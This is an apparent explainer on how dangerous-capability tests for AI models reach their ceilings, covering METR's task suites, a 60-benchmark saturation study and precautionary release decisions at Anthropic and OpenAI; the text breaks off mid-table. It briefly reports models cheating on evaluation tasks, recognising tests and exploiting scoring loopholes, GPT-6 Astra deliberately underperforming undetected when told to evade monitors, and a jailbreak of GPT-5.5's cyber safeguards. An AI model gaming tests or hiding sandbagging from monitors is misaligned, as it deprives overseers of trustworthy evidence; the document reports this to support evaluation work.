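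Testing would take less time if evaluators had higher rate limits, a separate connection for each tester, and access to the model's reasoning, which helps reviewers spot cheating. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it access and tokens, so companies can provide these when they choose to, but they are under little pressure to do more. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators depend on companies granting access voluntarily and therefore "have to stay on their good side". Chan attributed short testing windows and limited API access to this dependence.

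Wider access would not have solved every problem. OpenAI gave METR generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning, a version without the usual guardrails and a guide to setting up its coding tool, but METR still had no robust time horizon because the model cheated too often. With Mythos 5, METR didn't have enough hard tasks ready to use, and extra days would have helped only if they had given METR enough time to make more. Limited access also cannot explain the 77-day wait for Gemini 3 Pro, because anyone could use the model after November 2025 and running the suite normally takes only about two weeks. Most of that wait probably came from METR's change of suite and its limited capacity.

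Review before publication may add a further delay. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, under an agreement meant to protect confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, and considers such reviews reasonable.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wants outside testing to take place during training, since a misaligned model could already cause harm inside the company. Starting earlier would also give testers more time and could catch dangers that a test just before launch would miss. But the model may change before its release, so they would need to repeat at least some tests on the final version.

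AISI ran into this difficulty with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI wasn't able to verify the final configuration. A few more days with the version OpenAI launched might have been more useful to AISI than several extra weeks with an earlier one.

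## How quickly tests reach their ceiling

Extra testing time helps an evaluator only if the test contains tasks that the model might fail. Once the best models solve nearly every task, three weeks of testing reveal little more than three days would. Few dangerous capability suites have a long public record of scores, so the broadest evidence on how often tests reach this ceiling comes from general tests of reasoning, coding and factual knowledge.

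### A study of 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 benchmarks, which are test suites for comparing models. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published between January 2022 and November 2025. From these and from widely cited papers, they chose text-based benchmarks with clear scoring and reasonably recent results.

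Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest score any model seems able to reach. If the scores are close together but low, the benchmark is called stagnated, because a better kind of model might still spread them out again. Matching human performance doesn't count as saturation, since two models can both beat people and still differ clearly.

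To measure this, they compare the best model's score, s1, with the fifth-best model's, s5:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, or roughly how much the gap could vary by chance because the benchmark has a limited number of questions. The index S is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with SE, and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger than SE. Akhtar and colleagues treat an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

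The standard error depends on how many questions the benchmark has:

SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / n]

By default, n is the square root of the number of questions. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated just because of their size.

Suppose the best model scores 95% on a benchmark with 100 questions and the fifth-best scores 90%. With the default n of 10, the standard error of the gap between them is 11.7 percentage points. The five-point gap is less than half of that, so S is about 0.83, which counts as high saturation. With n set to the full 100 questions, the same scores give a standard error of only 3.7 points and an S of about 0.16, which counts as low saturation.

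Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or more. These counts depend heavily on n. When Akhtar and colleagues set n to the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

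S can also mislead evaluators who need to rule out a dangerous capability. The formula uses only the gap between models' scores, so it can't distinguish a test that models have nearly solved from one on which they have all stalled at a low score. If five models score between 20% and 22% on a 100-question test of weapons skills, S is 0.99, although the models still fail about four questions in five. A more dangerous error is a low S when the best model has reached the ceiling. If the best model solves all 40 tasks in a hacking test and the fifth-best solves 60% of them, S is only 0.015. The test still separates the top five well, but evaluators can no longer tell how capable the most dangerous of them is.

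### Why a snapshot can't give a test's useful life

Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The trend was not statistically significant, and with 60 benchmarks split into three age groups, a handful of cases could produce a difference of that size. Akhtar and colleagues still consider age one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation, because it stood out in a model that accounted for other properties.

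The high saturation in the youngest group is more striking. By this measure, the saturated benchmarks in that group had useful lives of less than two years. The study can't show how much less, because it recorded each benchmark's scores only once. Two saturated three-year-old benchmarks would look the same in the data even if one had lasted four months and the other 35.

The study may also be missing some of the tests that saturated fastest, because it left out benchmarks without reasonably up-to-date scores, and developers have little reason to keep reporting scores on a test that every model passes. Models were much weaker in the older benchmarks' early years, so the survival of those benchmarks is weak evidence of how long a similar test released today would last.

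Measuring a test's useful life properly would require a history of its scores. Researchers would record when each test was released and when its top scores clustered near the ceiling. They would count tests that hadn't yet saturated as having lasted at least until the date of measurement. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that future work track scores continuously, which would make this analysis possible.

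### Which designs lasted longer

Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index, S, is calculated. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions instead of 100 and the scores are still 95% and 90%, S falls from 0.83 to 0.16 without any change in the models. Larger benchmarks are still useful because more questions make it easier to detect small differences. But adding questions of the same difficulty doesn't raise the ceiling, since a model that can answer all such questions will get a perfect score however many there are.

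Adding questions is also expensive when specialists have to write them. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $1,200 or so per question, so a version with 10,000 questions would cost about $12 million. Harder questions would probably be a better use of the money.

Keeping the test data private didn't seem to help, since private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. Akhtar and colleagues advise developers not to rely on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak, but the result is plausible because models that can't memorise the answers can still get better at the skill being tested. Evaluators have other good reasons to keep weapons questions private.

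The answer format, multiple choice or free response, made no meaningful difference either, but benchmarks written or selected by experts held up better than others of a similar age. This is encouraging for tests like SecureBio's, which are slow to build because they depend on experts, though expert-made benchmarks may also differ in other ways.

Forty of the 60 had documented flaws, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or overlap with training data. A flawed test can have a ceiling well below 100%. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that knows the subject perfectly will score about 90%. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that even SWE-bench Verified, the hand-checked version of SWE-bench, has tests that reject working solutions. Evaluators need to check the questions a model misses for flaws before they conclude that it can't do them.

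### The ceiling of METR's suites

METR has published repeated measurements with its test suites, so its records show how a suite approaches its ceiling over time. A wide confidence interval for the best model is a good sign that a suite is near its ceiling. The estimate depends on where the model starts to fail, and a model near the ceiling fails too rarely to show that point clearly.

Suppose the ten hardest tasks in a suite each take a person 16 hours. With METR's curve and β = 1, a model that solves six of them has an estimated time horizon of 24 hours. The estimate rises to 37 hours for seven tasks, 64 for eight and 144 for nine, so one lucky success can more than double it.

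METR's intervals widened in this way. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra, and the others come from METR's comparison of its first two suites.

| Model | Suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 56 minutes | 28 to 94 minutes | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | March 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.7 hours | 4.1 |
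| Claude Opus 4.5 | March 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

The first suite could measure the best models fairly precisely for most of 2025. By December, nine months after its release, it could only place Opus 4.5 between a quarter of a working day and more than two and a half days. The enlarged suite of January 2026 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to roughly the width of GPT-5's. Weeks later, the enlarged suite's interval for Opus 4.6 was wider than the first suite's had been for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

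When METR released the enlarged suite, it acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the suite was already "nearly saturated", and measuring stronger models would require longer tasks. On 2 April, Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, 99 days after releasing the suite, METR added its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

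METR had more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but this delayed the ceiling only briefly. The added tasks came from the same collection as many of the old ones, so they mostly made measurements more precise within a range of difficulty that models were about to exceed. Larger benchmarks have the same limit if they only add more tasks of the same kind. Those tasks help evaluators compare current models, but evaluators need harder ones to prepare for the next models.

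Even the official intervals were probably too narrow. ErnestScribbler found that they widen by another 14% if the calculation allows for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This uncertainty matters most for the long tasks near the ceiling, whose human completion times are mostly guesses.

### How much headroom the November suite restored

METR published its next suite on 20 November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues, 196 days after the notice. The wait was about twice as long as the period for which METR had considered the January suite reliable at the frontier. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.5 in 196 days. Anyone who relied on METR's public suite during the wait had no dependable measurement of that growth.

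The new suite has much longer tasks. Faisal reports that it puts GPT-6 Astra at about one working week (40 hours). If that estimate is reliable, METR has raised the ceiling from 16 hours to at least 40, which is 1.3 doublings or almost five months of progress. But GPT-6 Astra had already reached the 40-hour level before the suite came out, so only the range above 40 hours matters for future models.

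That room depends on where the new measurements become unreliable. At the same doubling time, a ceiling of 80 hours would leave 3.6 months, 160 hours would leave 7.2, and 320 hours would leave 10.8. The last two suites came out almost ten months apart. If the next one takes as long, the November suite needs a ceiling of about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, to last until then.

Choosing the right ceiling in advance would have been hard. In January, Cotra forecast an 80% chance that horizons would be no longer than about 40 hours at the end of 2026. A team that used this forecast to set a ceiling with an 80% chance of lasting the year would have chosen 40 hours, and models reached about that level by November.

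The figures in hours are also less certain than before, because most of the human completion times are estimates. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially as suites gain longer tasks. The plots show whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. If they aren't, METR could double the length of its longest tasks and gain very little headroom.

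The open-ended tasks in the November suite should take longer to saturate than coding problems with automatic scoring, because no model has mastered them yet. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's tasks that require judgement have more headroom but measure progress less precisely, so nobody knows how much longer they will take to reach their ceiling. According to Faisal, METR rated every model of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", which is a large improvement in one year. The suite has only a few such tasks and the grades are coarse, so nobody can calculate a doubling time or predict when models will do the work well. Matt Putz, who worked on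 the update, told MIT Technology Review that tasks requiring judgement are much harder to study and especially to quantify.

### Biology and hacking tests

Cybench has the clearest record of saturation of any dangerous capability test. The Virology Capabilities Test still left a lot of room for higher scores when it was released.

| Test | Released | Evidence about its ceiling | Time from release |
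|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | August 2024 | Best model solves every task tested, April 2026 | At most 20 months |
| METR's first suite | March 2025 | Interval for the best model becomes very wide, December 2025 | 9 months |
| METR's enlarged suite | January 2026 | METR calls results above 16 hours unreliable, May 2026 | 99 days |
| Virology Capabilities Test | April 2025 | Best model scores 44%, above the typical virologist | Not saturated at release |

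The dates for Cybench and the virology test don't show that hacking tests reach their limits faster than biology tests. Two tests are too few to show this, and they reached different kinds of limit. Cybench ran out of unsolved tasks, while the virology test came out after models had already overtaken the typical virologist. If a developer's safeguards depend on whether models outperform the typical virologist, the test came too late to serve as a warning, even though scores can still rise from 44% to 100%.

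Hacking tests may saturate sooner, however. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the solutions. It is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A program can instantly check a stolen flag, so hacking should be relatively easy to train. Automatic scoring makes a test suite cheap to run, but it also tends to select the skills on which models improve fastest.

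The finding that tests with written answers saturate as quickly as multiple-choice tests is consistent with this. For training, it matters whether an answer can be verified easily, whatever its format, and software can check a computer program or mathematical solution even when a model writes it in its own words.

Recent biology scores seem to have stalled rather than reached the ceiling. GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra both scored about 60% on LifeSciBench. Astra may be little better than Sol at life science, or the remaining questions may be much harder than the rest. Some answers in the answer key may also be wrong or disputed, as SecureBio suspected of several in its own test. Evaluators could ask specialists to re-examine the questions that every leading model misses. If the specialists agree with the key, models still have room to improve on the test.

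The laboratory test in Active Site's trial was so hard that only about one participant in 20 completed the core sequence, with or without AI. Taking a long time to saturate does not by itself make a test good. A test that almost nobody passes will saturate slowly, but it is also poor at detecting improvement, because AI may help participants without getting many more of them to the end.

Tests of the same skill can reach their ceilings at very different times. GPT-6 Astra reportedly scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws. Evaluators can no longer use ExploitBench to tell whether the next version is better at exploiting flaws, but they can still use ExploitGym. If they ran only ExploitGym, however, they might underestimate how reliably the model handles easier targets.

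METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside its main suite, but with very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Evaluators in each field therefore have to measure how much headroom their own tests have. They can't tell from the November suite whether a virology test will reach its ceiling in months or years.

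### What evaluators can learn from a perfect score

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI is right that even a test saturated on release shows what models can do, and a high score is often better evidence than a low one. A model may score badly because evaluators chose the wrong prompts or gave it too few tokens. Neither problem can explain a perfect score, so evaluators don't have to spend weeks on elicitation before believing it.

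Evaluators have to rule out cheating and memorisation. If the model found the answers in its training data or broke into the scoring program, a perfect score may not be evidence of the skill at all. A perfect score on a small test is also weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Mythos Preview scored 35 out of 35 on Cybench, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it can solve at least 92% of similar tasks. AISI had only six hacking tasks rated at eight hours or more, and solving all six implies a success rate of at least 61%, also with 95% confidence. Both figures assume that the tasks are a fair sample, and they count repeated attempts at a task as one because repeats add little information.

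Even a score of 61% is alarming if the tasks are close to a real attack, and it is certainly enough to reject the claim that the model lacks the ability. But a perfect score sets no upper limit on the model's ability, and Burnham's argument is weaker here. How useful such a score is depends on whether the test's ceiling is above or below the level where the danger begins.

A developer might start to prepare safeguards when a model's horizon reaches 8 hours and believe that serious danger begins at 64 hours. A suite with a 16-hour ceiling can show that the model has passed 8 hours, but a model that solves every task could have a horizon of 20 hours or 200 and get the same perfect score. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the developer has about six months left before a 20-hour model's successors reach 64 hours, whereas a 200-hour horizon means that models passed 64 hours about six months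 ago.

If the suite's ceiling were 100 hours, saturation would matter much less, because evaluators would see the model approach and pass the 64-hour threshold before it solved every task. A team that builds a test for a fixed threshold should therefore care more about whether its hardest tasks lie beyond that threshold than about how long the test will last.

A saturated test suite can't help with forecasts either. Evaluators can estimate when models will reach the next threshold while scores are still rising, but after several perfect scores in a row, they can't tell whether progress has sped up, slowed down or stopped.

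Evaluators can keep using an old suite for longer by requiring greater reliability. METR also calculates the horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, and its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes. That is almost four doublings below 16 hours, or about 14 months of headroom at the faster doubling time. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the 80% measure can still track progress after the 50% measure becomes unreliable.

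This approach has limits. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result, because no model can succeed 99% of the time if 2% of the tasks are impossible. Reliability also matters less to many attackers than to ordinary users. A criminal whose model has a 20% chance of breaking into a server would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, but an 80% horizon could still make such a model look much safer than it is.

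Stricter scoring can also restore some headroom. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A program may pass every test and still be too badly written for anyone to use. Stricter scoring makes more sense for AI research than for hacking, where a badly written exploit that works is as dangerous as a well-written one.

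Saturated suites remain useful for testing weaker models. Cybench can no longer measure the progress of the best models, but it can still show when a smaller or cheaper model reaches the level that Claude Mythos Preview reached in April 2026. This matters if many more people can run that model, or if its developer has released it without safeguards.

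## What developers and assessors decide when tests cannot rule out danger

When a model reaches a test's ceiling, the developer still has to decide whether to release it. Companies used to justify releases with low scores, reasoning that a model that did badly on a biology quiz presumably couldn't help anyone build a bioweapon. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that such arguments would fail within a year. Lawrence Chan, then at METR, thought the industry was "not at all" ready to replace them with proof that safeguards work.

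Four releases between May 2025 and September 2026 show what Anthropic and OpenAI did when low scores were no longer available.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 includes filters that block help with weapons, as well as stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

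In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, a first for the company, without having established that the model needed them. The company said it could no longer rule out the danger as clearly as it had for earlier models. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a bioweapon, and those who had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The trial tested only written plans, but Anthropic considered the result too close to its limit to dismiss.

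This is a precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. It makes sense if unnecessary safeguards cost much less than a missed danger. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, C the cost of safeguards it turns out not to need, and M the cost of releasing a dangerous model without them. Adding safeguards is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

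p > C / (C + M)

If missing a dangerous capability would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should add safeguards once the chance of danger exceeds 1%. The developer can therefore act on an inconclusive result instead of waiting months for a better test.

### Claude Opus 4.6

When Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached either of two higher thresholds. CBRN-4 concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

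Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had roughly reached the scores set in advance as the limit for easily ruling out dangerous capability in AI research. On one task, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance, so the standard setup may have understated its ability. Anthropic based its judgment mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model, using current or near-future tools, could replace an entry-level researcher.

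METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined this survey using unpublished material from Anthropic. Five of the 16 employees had at first given a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never answered the question directly, and the original version of the review (METR, 2026) criticised Anthropic for counting that person as a no.

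The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 40% would tick the same box as one who put it at zero. By the formula above, a 50% cut-off makes sense only if missing a dangerous model is no worse than adding unnecessary safeguards. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%. It also doubted that employees can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. Staff estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, according to the system card, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026).

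METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Its reasons included its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic could not have had evidence from public use before the release. METR published the review on 8 May, three months after the model came out, and the review's conclusion did not cover the stronger Claude Mythos Preview.

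When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised as a precaution to write a report on sabotage risks for every stronger frontier model, which made the survey less important. Under its policy, a model that crosses the AI research threshold needs such a report and ASL-3 security. Anthropic could therefore meet the requirement without settling whether Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. It published the report on 10 February, five days after releasing the model. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

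For biology, Anthropic relied on a trial with experts. Opus 4.6 helped them slightly less than Opus 4.5 had, and it still made critical errors that would have caused the protocols to fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CBRN-4, but acknowledged this was less clear than it would like. Anthropic had a limited understanding of who might attempt an attack and which abilities would matter, partly because it lacked access to restricted information, so harder test questions alone would not resolve the uncertainty.

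In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards because it was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a weapons threshold. It left its safeguards unchanged in February 2026, although it was unsure whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the next threshold. The trials partly justify the difference, since Opus 4 had clearly helped people write plans, while Opus 4.6 still made mistakes serious enough to make harder work fail. But Anthropic had published no fixed rule for how much doubt required stronger safeguards.

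Staff also used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests it was undergoing, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but warned that teams in a hurry might accept code they don't fully understand. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process was breaking down and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

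### GPT-5.3-Codex

Opus 4.6 had also saturated Anthropic's hacking tests, and in internal testing it showed signs of abilities that staff had not expected until later. Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking, so these results did not trigger any required safeguards, but Anthropic said it would prioritise harder tests and closer monitoring.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, does have thresholds for hacking, called High and Critical. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High but expected its models to reach it soon. It then found that GPT-5.2-Codex also fell short. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High but could not rule it out, so it activated the safeguards for that level. According to Fortune (2026), these included safety training, automated monitoring, and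 limiting advanced capabilities to trusted users.

OpenAI had written its threshold in advance, so doubt about the model's ability led directly to stronger safeguards. Anthropic had clearer evidence that its tests could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, but it had no rule for what to do in that case.

Precautionary classification can also make it harder to determine later when models acquired dangerous skills. OpenAI's "high" label for cybersecurity doesn't by itself show whether a model had dangerous hacking skills or OpenAI couldn't rule them out. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, which sounds like a measurement.

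### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

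The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. It had also begun to monitor all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as at release.

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the classification. OpenAI relied on both Astra's perfect ExploitBench score and a newer test with 20 serious flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. These flaws were disclosed between June and August, and the newest were at most a month old when OpenAI published its conclusion. OpenAI could make the test this quickly because it kept the design of ExploitBench and replaced the flaws.

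A test with only 20 tasks can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out. Astra did far better than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws in the process.

Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control. These tests were much closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score, though OpenAI still had to judge whether success on a few targets showed that Astra could attack "many".

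OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and began releasing the model on 3 September. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. The Hugging Face break-in caused some of the delay. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks afterwards and did not restart one large run until 28 August.

### Safeguards need tests too

A developer that can't show a model is incapable of harm has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in its tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

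Safeguard tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, which uses hidden text to give a model new instructions, because recent models had saturated them. On a separate test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts. Anthropic had also built harder safeguard tests for Opus 4.6 because the old ones were close to saturation. Adding safeguards as a precaution therefore reduces the need for capability tests but increases the need for safeguard tests, and teams have to keep both up to date.

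Monitoring also became less dependable. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. Other OpenAI tests suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules without such instructions. But if a model can hide that it is failing on purpose, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published that February by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had raised this concern in general terms. It warned that reliable testing before release was becoming harder because models more often recognised when they were being tested and exploited loopholes in how evaluators scored them, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. It also warned that the results of these tests don't reliably show how useful or risky a model will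 be in practice.

Building tests faster would solve only part of the problem. Even a new suite that is far from saturated can give misleading results if models behave differently when tested. The report also noted that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons, so Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was not unusual.

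### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Refusals and limits on customers' access do little about automated AI research, which takes place inside the company. The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 also sets a threshold that a suite of tasks can't measure directly. Cotra summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI a plausible cause of the speedup.

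METR investigated this kind of acceleration inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

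The main public measurement compares how fast scores rose on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before and after October 2025. The answer depends on the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
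| Scores from all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when other developers are included. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

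These figures don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, because the interval extends well below and well above two. Cotra thinks it has. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold.

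According to METR, Anthropic said it redacted parts of the assessment to avoid helping other developers advance. The redactions removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR told readers what kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

### What access gains and costs

METR published its assessment 12 weeks after it began work at Anthropic, whereas almost ten months passed between the releases of its last two task suites. An assessment like this needs no new tasks or human baselines, and records of staffing or computing power, unlike test scores, have no upper limit. But the main estimate still comes from benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. Repeating the measurement will require harder benchmarks.

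METR avoided some of the build time by relying heavily on Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed their work. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

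The terms have improved in at least one respect. During the spring review of the Opus 4.6 case, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR wanted to limit to a right to redact. In November, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

Access also gave METR Anthropic's private estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which an outside test could not have shown. Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration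 overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

More independent access would make these assessments easier to trust. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. CSIS wants Congress to fund independent evaluators' access, and wants agencies that buy frontier models to require reassessment whenever performance changes materially. These proposals would make the public less reliant on a developer's permission, though they would not make tests quicker to build.

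### Precaution and commercial pressure

The case for relying on precaution is strongest in hacking. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before it was sure the model was dangerous, and better evidence then confirmed the concern. If it had been wrong, the controls would have caused delays and blocked some legitimate work. Anthropic made a similar choice with Opus 4. A developer that already has effective safeguards and is willing to use them can tolerate a test that is ready a few weeks late.

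This gets harder at higher thresholds. Each time a developer can't rule out a danger, it needs the next level of safeguards, which may not exist yet. C in the formula may then grow from a few unnecessary refusals to months without a new product while competitors release theirs. A delay like that gives the developer a strong reason to decide that p is small.

Critics of these decisions can point to that incentive. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy made the final decision on Opus 4.6. Their evidence on AI research came largely from a survey of colleagues. Anthropic told respondents in the introduction that the survey's purpose was to rule ASL-4 in or out, and it followed up with the people whose answers implied more risk. A company preparing to sell shares has further reasons to care how investors see such findings, though it isn't obvious whether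 they would welcome or fear faster AI research.

Developers did not yield to commercial pressure in every case. OpenAI delayed its most important model, and Anthropic invited an evaluator that had already criticised its evidence. Expert judgement is also not necessarily worse than measurement. The experts who had Astra attack a hardened browser produced more convincing evidence than a perfect benchmark score did, because other specialists can check a working exploit.

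Judgement is a much weaker substitute for tests when a developer uses it to show that a danger is absent. Others can't inspect an employee's impression that a model couldn't do a researcher's job the way they can inspect an exploit. For hacking, precautionary safeguards have so far made late tests tolerable. For AI research, Anthropic's February decision fits the critics' account better, because the tests could no longer rule out the danger, the survey couldn't support ruling it out confidently, and much of the reassuring evidence arrived after release. Astra's delay lasted only weeks, so it provides little evidence of what a developer would do if it couldn't rule out a danger and the necessary safeguards would take another year.

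## How fast evaluator staff and budgets are growing

Late tests would matter less if evaluators were growing fast enough to build the next ones sooner. AISI has the most useful record of this growth because its leaders have publicly reported staff numbers since its first year.

### AISI's staff

| Date | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | AI researchers in the parent department | 1 |
| February 2024 | Technical researchers | 23 |
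| May 2024 | Technical researchers | More than 30 |
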